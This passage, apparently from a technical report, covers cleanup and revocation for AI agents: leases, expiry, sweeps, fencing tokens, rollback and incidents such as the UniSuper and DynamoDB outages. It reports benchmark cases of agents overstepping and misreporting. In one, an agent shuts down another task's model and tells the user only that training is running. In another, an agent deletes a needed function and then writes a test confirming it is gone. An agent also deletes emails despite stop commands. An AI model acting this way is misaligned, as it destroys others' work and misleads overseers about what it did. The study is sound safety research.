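The order of deletion matters less when everything is in one sandbox, because the broker can delete the whole sandbox at once. When a program ends, Kang and colleagues' ThunderAgent system removes the program's sandboxes, closes its network connections and frees its share of computing capacity. With this automatic teardown, disk use stayed nearly constant over time.

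Sandboxes for OpenHands, one of the coding agents in the tests, averaged more than 10 gigabytes each, so a hundred forgotten ones would fill a terabyte. A lighter agent's sandboxes needed about 2 gigabytes each. The 4.2-fold saving in disk space comes from runs with OpenHands, and it also depends on how long the test lasted, because disk use grows linearly without teardown.

### When a deletion fails

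Kubernetes can delete a Job a set time after it completes or fails, as its *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* explains. It waits for any finalizers, then deletes the Job and its dependents. If the deletion fails, the controller logs the error and puts the Job back in a queue that limits how often it retries, according to the source code in *ttlafterfinished_controller.go*.

The timer never starts for a Job that doesn't finish, so it would not have stopped Ash's two endless scripts. According to the documentation, extending the limit after it has passed may not save the Job, even if the request succeeds. A broker should refuse late renewals, because an agent that received a false confirmation would keep working on a machine that was about to be deleted.

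Deletion requests must be safe to repeat. Suppose the web shop's lease ends at 13:00 and the broker asks the provider to delete the third machine but gets no reply. The broker can't tell whether the machine was deleted, so it has to retry. If it repeats the request with the provider's unique identifier, an answer of "not found" means the machine is already gone. If it used the machine's name instead, and another agent had since rented a machine with the same name, the retry would delete the wrong one.

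Each hour of failed attempts costs $2 in this example, so the broker can keep trying for a while before it alerts the owner. But some failures don't clear up on their own. Red Hat's *The hidden dangers of terminating namespaces* describes objects that stay in the terminating state because the controller that should remove their finalizer is unavailable or no longer exists.

Removing the finalizer by hand would delete the stuck record, but Kubernetes' documentation advises against this unless the person knows what the finalizer was for and has done that cleanup another way. With the test machine, it would delete the record but leave the machine running. It is better for the broker to list the machine as "expired, not yet removed" and count it against the agent's spending limit until the provider confirms it is gone.

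### Sweeping for things without a lease

Expiry and retries start from a record, so they miss anything an agent created without going through the broker. A sweep instead checks everything that exists. Kubernetes runs several regular sweeps. On each machine, it removes unused containers every minute and looks for unused software images every five minutes. It also removes Pods assigned to a machine that no longer exists.

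Boskos, a tool from the Kubernetes project, applies the idea to whole cloud projects, each of which can contain many machines and disks. It keeps a pool of projects for software tests, and each test is supposed to return the project it takes. Tekton, a system for building and testing software, uses Boskos for its own tests and starts a separate Pod just to send heartbeats, as Tekton's *boskos release* describes. Boskos's Reaper looks for projects that have an owner but haven't been updated for some time. It resets their state so that another part, the Janitor, can clean them for the next test.

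The Janitor doesn't have to work out what each machine is for, because nobody keeps anything important in a test project. A sweep of the web shop's main account would be riskier, since that account holds both the live server and the forgotten test machines, and none of them has a lease. The owner could avoid the problem by giving agents a separate cloud account. A nightly sweep could then delete anything in that account that has no current lease and is more than an hour old. The one-hour minimum protects machines that the broker has just rented. At worst, the three test machines would run for 25 hours and cost $150.

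A sweep can also apply a default time limit to things that nobody labelled. Kubernetes Janitor's *kube janitor* describes a separate tool that goes through a whole Kubernetes system and deletes whatever has passed its limit, which can be set on the object itself or come from a general rule. One suggested use is a seven-day limit on areas for trying things out.

Two cleanup systems can interfere with each other. The Kubernetes documentation warns against running outside cleanup tools on its machines, because they may remove containers that should exist. An agent that decides to tidy up a shared machine could do the same.

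### A program that wakes up after its lease has ended

The holder of an expired lease may only have stalled, and could still resume its work. Martin Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes out a lease on a shared file, reads the file and then stalls until after the lease expires. Meanwhile, a second program takes over the lease and changes the file. The first program then resumes and overwrites the new version with its old one.

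HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault. Some programming languages periodically pause a program to clear unused memory, and these pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes. The network can cause the same problem by delivering a write late. In one incident at GitHub, packets took about 90 seconds to arrive. An agent may also pause for a more ordinary reason, such as waiting overnight for a person to approve its next step.

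The program can't protect itself by checking its lease just before it writes, because the pause may come between the check and the write. Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lease. The holder has to send its number with every write:

1. Program A gets the lease with the number 33, then stalls.
2. A's lease ends.
3. Program B gets the lease with the number 34 and writes to the file. The storage server remembers 34.
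4. A wakes up and sends its write with the number 33. The server has already seen 34, so it rejects the write.

The laboratory instruments in LAP reject old commands in this way. The project behind etcd, a store for small pieces of shared data, publishes two small programs that it says reproduce both the fault and the remedy. Kleppmann proposed the numbers while criticizing Redlock, a locking method that doesn't produce them. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann replied that it made some good points but didn't change his conclusions.

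The storage server has to check the numbers, so the remedy doesn't work with a service that ignores them. The server rejects A's write only because B has already written. If A had resumed before B wrote, the server would have accepted the number 33. This matters for agents because usually nobody takes over an agent's expired lease, so no number 34 is issued. The broker therefore has to tell the server directly that 33 is no longer valid.

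### Work that continues after a stop

An agent's own software can also let actions take place after a run has been stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for building agents, using test programs with no language model. Each program started a tool, then cancelled the run or let a deadline pass while the tool was still working, and recorded when the tool's action took place.

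| Framework | Could the action happen after a reported cancellation? | Could it happen after a reported timeout? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | No; it refuses timeouts on tools it can't interrupt |
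| CrewAI | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |

These frameworks couldn't interrupt a busy thread, which is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. Khan's tests show that late actions can happen, but not how often. He considers them less serious than the failures he found in approval steps, since only the action in progress gets through. But even one late action can be a problem for a lease system. If the tool was renting a machine, that machine could appear just after the broker had finished deleting the others.

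Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that blocks any further action from a cancelled run. It prevented every violation he had measured on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if every action passes through it.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which describes the software that surrounds a model, similarly requires that after a stop, no tool or model request starts, the software withdraws open requests for approval, and helper agents stop too. The harness it describes passed tests of all three, although one stop test failed once in ten runs for no known reason. The program also crashed on exit after a correct stop and skipped the commands that should run at the end of a session, so any cleanup instructions a developer had put there would not have run.

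The problem gets harder when an agent has passed work to other systems. In their paper on revocation, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. Its controller then gets confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. All three look like success, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

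The protocol has two parts. A *cut* stops the issuer from granting anything more under the old authority. A *fence* at each service then rejects any later action that relies on that authority. The service must also account for every action it accepted before its fence was in place. If a worker is also serving a second task with its own valid permission, the protocol moves the worker onto that permission instead of shutting it down.

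Zhu and Wang tested this with actions that a program had scheduled before the stop. With cancellation alone, the late action went through in both cases, and with a cut alone, it went through in the one case tested. With a cut and a fence, the service rejected it in both cases, and also after a restart and when a second process was working from out-of-date information. These are among 17 small cases on a local test system, so they don't show how real providers would behave.

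The protocol ends by reporting that nothing can still act under the old authority, that something can, or that the result is unknown. It never treats "unknown" as success, however long it has waited. This is reasonable because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is in transit between them. But some providers offer no way to check, and with those the broker may never get a definite answer.

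Even a fence can fail to reach the place where it is needed. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways that check agents' tool calls, and two receivers that each pass revocations on to four of the gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but the researchers had blocked one from passing it on. In every round, 112 of the 225 calls that should have failed took effect. That share follows from the design, because the four cut-off gateways handled exactly 112 of the calls. The important result is that the sender saw the same successful delivery whether or not the gateways had received the revocation.

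Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent that could choose its next call after each result. When the revocation reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it didn't, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the revocation and a separate check has found no further effects. A broker applies the same rule to deletion when it confirms with the provider that a machine is gone.

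### Asking the agent to clean up

The *InfraBench* results suggest that agents often leave cleanup unfinished. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can clean up safely when cleanup is the whole task. If they could do so when asked, this machinery might seem unnecessary.

Researchers took 34 popular Python projects and put back old code that the developers had since deleted, which made some of the projects' tests fail. In each of 200 tasks, an agent had an hour to find and remove the obsolete code without damaging the rest, and it couldn't see the final tests. The average task required deleting 257 lines across about 16 files.

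The best of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23% of the tasks and deleted, on average, 76% of the lines it should have deleted. Only 2.1% of all the unsuccessful runs removed no lines at all.

In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed at the start, so Yuan and colleagues could check whether the agent broke them. All seven models broke passing files at least once, and this happened in 115 of 791 runs (about 15%). In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also repaired at least one failing test file, so someone who looked only at the repairs would have thought the cleanup was going well.

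The agents' own checks could mislead them too. In one task, the model Kimi K3 deleted a function the project still needed. It then wrote a test to check that the function was gone, and the test passed.

Three of the models also tried 40 of the tasks with an instruction to repair the software but no mention of cleanup. The share of obsolete lines they removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 15% of the tasks, but it removed 37% of the obsolete lines instead of about 70%. An owner who wants old code removed should explicitly ask for its removal.

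An agent needs to know exactly what to remove. When Yuan and colleagues told agents which files contained obsolete code, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 20% to 17.5%. The agents still had to decide which lines in those files the project needed.

*RepoClean* is good evidence against telling an agent to look around and delete whatever seems unnecessary. However, it tests removing old code from someone else's project, which is harder than deleting one's own temporary files, and it doesn't cover machines or processes. An agent that only cancels its own leases has an easier job, because the broker's list already shows what the agent created.

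## When expiry destroys something still needed

The broker's list shows what an agent created and when each lease ends, but not whether anyone has since come to depend on it. If the web shop's owner had moved the shop's search page onto one of the three test machines because it was fast, the broker would still delete that machine when its lease ended. The main objection to expiry by default is that such a deletion can take a business offline, while leaving a forgotten machine running costs $2 an hour.

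### A blank field at Google Cloud

In May 2024, the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost one of its private clouds, a set of servers reserved for its own virtual machines. Its members couldn't get into their accounts for over a week, according to CyberInsider's *Google Cloud Shares Details on Incident Impacting 620,000 People*.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to a field left blank during setup. In early 2023, Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool because UniSuper needed capacity in a particular place. The system filled the blank field with a fixed term of one year, a default nobody knew about at the time, and deleted the private cloud when the term ended.

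Google notifies customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested. UniSuper got no notice because it hadn't requested the deletion. The deletion itself should trigger the warning, rather than the request, since a customer who has requested a deletion already knows about it.

The private cloud covered two zones, which are separate parts of a cloud region, but the deletion applied to both. UniSuper's backups survived because they were in a different Google service. Staff from both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the private cloud, its network and security settings, and its applications. UniSuper came back online on May 15, according to TechSpot.

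The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) gives a more alarming account, in which the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google if it hadn't kept a backup with another company. Google later said that the backups in its own storage were intact and that outside backup software helped with the recovery. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also had access to the systems.

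Expiry by default requires a blank field to produce a limited term, so this wasn't a simple bug. But a lease also tells the holder the term and gives them a chance to renew it, and UniSuper had neither. A broker should therefore show the owner every end date and send a warning before any deletion, whatever caused it. Showing the date takes almost no effort, though warnings turn out to take more.

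Google retired the tool, checked all its other private clouds and changed the behavior that had marked this kind of private cloud for deletion. For a pension fund's main systems, that change is better than a longer expiry term, because somebody should have decided to keep those systems when they went into service.

### The cleanup behind the October 2025 outage

UniSuper's private cloud was in use for the whole year. In the Amazon outage of October 2025, a cleanup program deleted something that had come back into use moments earlier.

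AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services rely on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect independently, so that the work continues if one of them fails. Late on October 19, two Enactors interfered with each other:

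1. Enactor A checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, then starts applying it.
2. A runs into long delays, during which the Planner produces many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applies one of the newer plans everywhere and starts a cleanup, which deletes plans much older than its own.
4. A finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry and overwrites B's plan with its old one.
5. The cleanup deletes A's plan because it is so old, and every address in the entry disappears with it.

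A's check was correct when A made it, but A checked only once, and by step 4 the answer had changed. A fencing token would have stopped the old plan at that step. The cleanup also wrongly treated a plan's age as evidence that nobody needed it.

With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply another, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. Customers regained access to DynamoDB between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m., nearly three hours after the failure began, but other services had trouble until the afternoon.

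The safeguard is to check whether anything is using the plan in the same indivisible step as deleting it, much as Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check does for changes. The drawback is that every user of a thing has to register with the system that deletes it. If a user crashes without removing its registration, the thing stays, so registrations would need leases too.

Amazon's account also describes real leases running out. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to check in with it every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases slowly timed out during the outage. This kind of expiry is much gentler than deletion, because a server without a lease only stops accepting new virtual machines. Those already running were unaffected.

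Restoring the leases was harder. So many servers needed one at once that the new leases timed out before the system could finish setting them up, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they did not restore all the leases until 5:28.

Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired without being refreshed. It couldn't start new ones, so some customers' databases stayed unavailable until early on October 21.

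If a broker that deletes things at expiry went down for five hours, every four-hour lease would end before the broker came back, and it might then start by deleting everything its agents were using. The broker could prevent this by pausing the countdown on all leases during its own outages, but leftovers would also last longer by the length of the outage.

The broker could also limit how many things it deletes in an hour. Amazon is adding a similar limit to its load balancers, which had taken too much working capacity out of service when their health checks became unreliable. If people took an hour to react to a faulty broker, a limit of ten deletions an hour would keep the loss to ten things, but clearing 200 real leftovers would take 20 hours.

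### A certificate with thirty days to spare

Most expiry outages are smaller. A website's certificate is a file that proves the site's identity to browsers until a fixed date. Software usually renews it well in advance. *MIX XPro Outage #7* (Patti, 2026) describes what happened when renewal failed at MIT xPRO, the university's site for professional courses.

The certificate was valid for 90 days from March 5. On May 4, with 30 days left, the renewal software requested a new one. To get it, the software had to prove that MIT controlled the web address, but it never succeeded, and after a week the certificate authority closed the attempt. The certificate expired on June 3 at 3:29 p.m. The first alert came nine minutes later, when the site was already showing customers errors.

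At 4:27, staff asked Claude to search the logs. On its advice, they deleted and re-created the certificate's record, and the site was back at 4:38. Patti traces the failure to a bug in MIT's code, which had sent another company's service a request to get a certificate for the same address.

The harm lasted only an hour because expiry had deleted nothing. But the 30 days of margin didn't help, because nobody knew the renewal had failed. A lease system should send an alert as soon as a renewal fails.

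Alerts can fail as well. On December 26, 2025, certificates expired for many of the web addresses behind Bazel, a tool for building software, and the outage lasted about 13 hours, according to Bazel. EngFlow's *December 2025 Bazel Central Registry Outage* (2026) reports that the automatic renewal had failed without sending a notification. A company called Certainly, which itself issues certificates, left expired ones on its test sites for 23 days in June 2026. djeffery's *Expired certificates on "Valid" and "Revoked" test websites* explains that a monitoring mistake had suppressed the alert.

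Warnings also cost money. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, used to email people before their certificates expired. Its *Expiration Notification Service Has Ended* (2025) says the service cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, required storing millions of email addresses, and made the organization's systems more complicated, while more and more subscribers had reliable automatic renewal. The Bazel and MIT outages, both caused by automatic renewal, happened after the decision to end the emails, though neither source says whether an email would have helped.

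For the web shop, a warning must go to the owner, because the agent's session may be over. Like approval requests, warnings should be rare, so the broker should send them only for things that would be hard to replace.

Expiry can also disable the tool needed to repair the damage. When a certificate inside two of its Mac apps expired in January 2026, Logitech (2026) couldn't send the fix automatically, because the updater relied on the same certificate. Customers had to download the fix themselves. A broker has the same weakness if its own cloud credentials can expire, because it then couldn't restore or delete machines.

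### Agents that take what is already in use

In those cases, software deleted or disabled something on a schedule. Agents also destroy work that is still running, simply because it is in their way. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 268 conflicts over resources such as disk space, network ports, graphics processors and meeting rooms. In each test, a running task held something that a new task needed. The researchers asked an agent to do the new task, then checked whether both tasks were working.

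The tests covered 17 models in three coding agents. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task but the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to train a model, found the graphics processor serving another model, and shut that model down. It told the user only that training was running.

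The agents recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in about two thirds of those they deliberately interfered anyway. With an added instruction to avoid affecting existing work, the overall rate was still 38.2%. In 31.9% of successful takeovers where the agent had deliberately interfered, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference.

Xie and colleagues built every case around a conflict, so these rates don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work. Like the *RepoClean* results, though, they are a reason not to let agents decide for themselves what is a leftover.

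Leases could help by recording who is using what, but only if the agent can't remove the record. In conflicts over locks and reservations, where the holder had an explicit claim, agents took over the resource in 54.5% of runs, the highest rate of the five conflict types. In one run, the agent found a lock file belonging to a running process, said "Let me clear the lock file and try again" and deleted it.

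The LeaseGuard broker enforces the claim while the task holding the lease is still healthy. When it refuses an action, it may offer an alternative, such as a different port or a temporary folder. The agent tried again after an intervention in 81 cases and finished safely in 73 of them. A simple ban on destructive commands also protected every existing task, but the two models completed only 15% and 7% of their own tasks under it.

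LeaseGuard's protection ends when the lease expires. Zhu and colleagues tested a case where a healthy job had missed its renewal, and the broker let another task destroy it. The broker's rules allowed this because its record showed only that the lease had expired.

They suggest three remedies: more reliable renewal, a trusted supervisor that vouches for the job, or a *grace period*, extra time after a lease ends for jobs that still pass a health check. They don't report testing the grace period. Its drawbacks depend on how reliable the health check is. If the check wrongly marks a job as dead, the job loses its protection, and if it relies on an outdated healthy result, a dead job keeps its place.

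A grace period needs a fixed end, because a useless job can pass a health check as easily as it can send a heartbeat. One extra day for the web shop's three machines would cost $144, which is a lot when they could be rented again in minutes. A grace period makes more sense for a job that has been computing for a week.

### Suspending before deleting

The broker could also suspend a machine when its lease ends and delete it later. The machine stops, but its disk and settings remain. If somebody needed it, they will notice and can ask for it back.

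Suspension still does harm if the system is in use. On May 20, 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, a company that runs other people's software, and Railway went offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. But a suspended system doesn't have to be rebuilt. UniSuper had its data throughout, and much of the work was restoring everything around it. If Google's system had only switched off the private cloud instead of deleting it, the fund would still have gone offline, but probably for hours rather than more than a week.

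A suspension has to last longer than the usual gap between uses. If the web shop has a program that prepares the accounts each January, the owner wouldn't notice if it were suspended for a week in June. The broker could then delete the program without a complaint, and the owner wouldn't find out until January.

With *recoverable deletion*, the system removes something from use but keeps a copy for a set time. Google Cloud lists this among its normal safeguards, along with advance notice and human involvement. Storing a copy costs less than keeping a machine, but restoring it takes longer, and the copy has to include the settings as well as the data.

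Neither safeguard suits the copy of the customer database, because a thief can still read a suspended or recoverable copy unless it is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. The shop still has the original, so the broker should delete the copy outright. When an agent requests something, it could state whether that thing can be recreated, and the broker could apply the safeguards only to things that can't be. The agent might be wrong, but for a copy of a database the broker could check the answer.

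### Whether the leftovers come back

These safeguards all keep things longer, so they could recreate the pile that expiry was meant to prevent. We can estimate the effect using the earlier example of two leftovers a day, each lasting three days. Suppose every leftover also goes through a one-day grace period, a week's suspension and 30 days of recoverable deletion.

| Stage | Length | Leftovers at any time | What they still cost |
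|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 3 days | 6 | Full rent |
| Grace period | 1 day | 2 | Full rent |
| Suspension | 7 days | 14 | Storage |
| Recoverable deletion | 30 days | 60 | Storage, usually less |

With the safeguards, the owner has 82 leftovers, compared with six under expiry alone, but only eight of the 82 are running. The total is still 82 after ten years because each stage has a fixed end. Without expiry, the owner would have about 7,300 by then.

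A warning before expiry is useful only if the owner can easily choose to keep the machine. But if keeping it takes one click, and the owner clicks without checking whether it is still needed, a leftover machine becomes permanent.

A decision to keep something has no end date, so leftovers can build up again. If the owner wrongly keeps one in twenty of the 730 leftovers each year, about 37 more become permanent annually, far fewer than if all 730 stayed.

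Everything permanent can be reviewed once a year, but the review becomes another hidden one-year term if the broker deletes things when nobody answers. The person who decided to keep something may have changed jobs, so the broker should respond to silence by asking whoever now pays for it. That takes somebody's time, so each decision to keep something should record a name and a reason that the next person can check.

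## Effects that an expiry date cannot remove

A yearly review can find a machine that somebody wrongly kept, and the broker can then delete it, but no review can undo the agent's email to the supplier.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, classifies effects as reversible, compensatable (a further action can make up for them) or irreversible. An action's effect can change class within minutes, depending on who has seen the result.

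### The email, the log and the database copy

Until somebody reads the email, deleting it from the supplier's mail server would undo almost everything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whoever runs a messaging channel for agents could unsend a harmful message, such as a worm that hijacks the agents that read it. But the shop doesn't run the supplier's server. Once one of the supplier's employees has read the question, they may spend an hour preparing a product feed or tell a colleague that the shop is changing its range. The owner can send a second email asking them to ignore the first, but that email would have effects of its own and wouldn't undo those of the first.

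A deleted log can be restored only from a copy made before the deletion. The owner may not notice the loss for months, until they investigate an old break-in and find no records for that period.

The broker deletes the copy of the customer database when its lease ends at 13:00, which restores the earlier state only if nobody has read the copy. But the agent made it to run queries, and the results went into its conversation. If the model runs on another company's servers, some customer details went there too. A nightly backup may also have picked up the copy. The broker has no record of either. If a thief downloaded the copy at noon, they still have it after 13:00. The shop can ask customers to change their passwords, but the thief will still have their home addresses.

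### Money, other people's decisions and notes

Ending a lease on a machine doesn't return the rent already paid, and sometimes it doesn't stop the next payment. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. When no reply arrives, the business pauses the agent, but the request may still be waiting at the payment provider and may go through minutes later. The proposed design records each operation before authorizing it, so the business can later get a complete account of which payments happened, but the records don't bring any money back.

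People also act on what an agent does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes an Australian telecommunications company whose bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot did not recall the technicians already on the road.

Some of these decisions can bind the owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorized remains bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith, without knowing that its authority has ended. In a case from 1879, a man remained bound to a trader who didn't know that the man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. When a permission lease expires, the supplier may still be entitled to assume that the agent speaks for the shop, so the owner has to tell the supplier as well.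 The proposed remedy is to send each revocation to the other party's system, which would then refuse the agent, and to record when the revocation arrived.

An agent's notes can influence agents that come after it. Suppose the web-shop agent wrongly writes in a shared file that the supplier's feed is unreliable. The broker can delete the note, but another agent may already have repeated the claim in its own summary or built it into a script. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair what was later derived from a bad entry. They point out that an attack needs only one route to succeed, while a repair has to cover every place where the bad information could come back into use.

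Marking a note as withdrawn doesn't reliably stop agents from using it either. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems for agents, and all five sometimes gave agents revoked facts. Agents acted on revoked policies even when their instructions prohibited it, and repeated revoked facts in what they wrote. A guard that checked each fact before the agent received it stopped some of these actions, including on a system that doesn't show whether a fact has been revoked.

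An Australian government standard, *Decommission*, tells agencies to remove an agent's specific data and memory when they shut it down. That covers the notes the agent kept for itself, but less clearly covers a note that another agent has since rewritten as its own.

### Holding an action back until someone confirms it

The most direct remedy is to delay the effect. The broker puts the supplier email in an outbox and shows it to the owner. Until it is sent, the email is an ordinary file, so it can have a lease. If nobody confirms it within four hours, the broker deletes it. The broker shouldn't send an email just because nobody objected, since the owner's silence would then produce a permanent effect.

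Some actions can't wait. If the agent needs the supplier's answer to find out why the shop is slow, holding the email stops the investigation. A hotel room may go to somebody else while the payment is on hold. The owner's approval can also go out of date during the delay, so the service should check it again when it commits the action.

Someone has to review each held action, and people approve requests less carefully as the number grows. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* would require explicit authorization only for actions that nothing can compensate for. This reduces the number of requests, but someone has to classify the actions correctly. In the web shop, a rule that holds emails and lets database queries through would look sensible, but it is the queries that could send customers' details to another company.

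### Keeping a copy of what the agent deletes

Recoverable deletion would have saved the log, but the agent deleted it to free disk space, and moving it to a trash folder on the same disk frees none. The broker would have to move the log to other storage and keep it there for, say, 90 days. An owner who discovered the break-in on day 100 would still have lost the log.

A saved copy is especially useful when an agent works faster than anyone can stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also describes an alignment director at Meta who saw an OpenClaw agent deleting her inbox. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

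Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, extend this idea from deleted files to most of what an agent changes. Their system saves restorable versions of the agent's surroundings, which they call statepoints. It handles local and remote changes differently:

- **Inside the sandbox,** it briefly freezes the running programs and saves the files and whatever memory has changed.
- **At outside services,** a proxy receives each request first and works out how to reverse it. For a database, the proxy saves the rows that a command will change or delete, runs the command and notes which rows it affected, all in one transaction. It refuses requests that it can't make reversible.

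To undo a failed attempt, the system reverses the changes made outside the sandbox, starting with the most recent, and then restores the sandbox. The agent keeps its memory of the attempt and receives a description of the restored state, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

In system and database administration tasks, all this added only 1% to 3% to the time an agent needed. Guo and colleagues also report that task quality improved by up to 15 times, but that figure comes from an agent that could retry from saved points in a Mario game, so it is weak evidence about repairing damage to a business.

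The prototype's proxy supports only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is using the agent's part of the service. That assumption fails in a live shop, where customers are placing orders. Suppose the agent changes a price from $40 to $4 by mistake, and the owner rolls the database back an hour later. The price is correct again, but the customers who bought at $4 still have their confirmation emails. If their orders were in the rolled-back rows, the shop no longer has a record of those orders.

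Rolling back only the agent undoes even less. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would have left the account with the wrong name.

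Wang and colleagues also had a language model analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of these runs were attempts to answer questions, so the figures are better evidence of repeated mistakes than of damage outside the agent.

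### Compensating for what has already happened

When it is too late to hold an action back and there is no copy to restore, the owner can take a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one. A refund is the usual example. If the hotel returns the $200 after a week, the travel business has still gone without the money for that week and may have paid an overdraft charge as a result. A refund of an accidental second payment is nearly as good as never having paid, but the hotel may not give one for a nonrefundable room.

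Chan and colleagues use "rollback" for any way of voiding or undoing an agent's actions, including the means of requesting this. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take down posts. Two people could also agree in advance to reverse a trade between their agents if a neutral third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Unlike a system of IDs for agents, which other parties have to recognize, rollbacks would be useful even if few organizations offered them.

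Undoing an agent's action often shifts the cost to somebody else. An online merchant can't predict demand well if agents' orders keep being undone, so merchants may resist rollbacks. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might have to step in, as the United States did by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Rollbacks also create moral hazard. If mistakes are easy to reverse, developers and users have less reason to watch their agents, and whoever runs the rollback system pays for their carelessness. Chan and colleagues propose insurance terms such as premiums and deductibles, so that users keep some of the cost. They didn't test either proposal. A physical injury caused by an agent that controls a robot can't be reversed, only prevented or compensated.

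Trying to repair damage can also repeat it. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the outside service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation got lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they succeeded in the normal run, they also handled the fault successfully only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of runs.

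The standard protection against duplicates is to attach a key to each request so that the service recognizes a repeat. On the three tasks where the service supported such keys, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. On five others, where the service had no protection against repeats, retrying caused a duplicate every time, with or without a key. The main study used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the gap between normal work and recovery also appeared with larger commercial models. A refund is also a request, so an agent that loses the confirmation could pay it twice. Sah and colleagues list faults during such compensation as a category but don't test them.

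Few published systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents and other materials about agents and found recovery or rollback clearly present in two. Another 38 covered it partially, often by mentioning rollback without specifying which effects it could undo. The systems may have controls that these materials leave out.

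### What stays in an organization

Effects on people and records can outlast the system that caused them. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organizations treat withdrawing an AI system as a technical shutdown, when much of its influence remains. The paper lists six kinds of debris: lost trust, responsibility that nobody has accepted, skills that staff have lost, distorted data, procedures built around the system, and lasting disadvantage for the people it treated unfairly. For example, a risk score may enter a client's record as fact, and staff may keep using it after the system that produced it is gone.

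This is plausible, but Frimpong offers limited evidence for it. The paper is conceptual and illustrates the argument with two cases, neither of which involves an agent of the kind discussed here. In one, Amazon developed a tool for scoring job applicants between 2014 and 2017, then dropped it because it had learned to favor men. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on Amazon's hiring is an inference, because nobody has published an independent account of what happened afterwards.

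The second case is much better documented. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The government resigned in January 2021, and fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation, according to reports that year.

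The Dutch case is strong evidence that switching a system off doesn't repair the harm it did. It is weaker evidence that a withdrawn system keeps shaping new decisions, since much of this harm followed from accusations made while the algorithm was in use. Officials' conduct also contributed to the harm, so we can't attribute all of it to the software.

Frimpong's proposed checklist for withdrawing a system includes preserving a record of its decisions, repairing harm, letting people contest results and naming someone who remains responsible. A broker could supply part of that record for an agent, but its records wouldn't show what people did with the results.

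### Proving that the consequences have been dealt with

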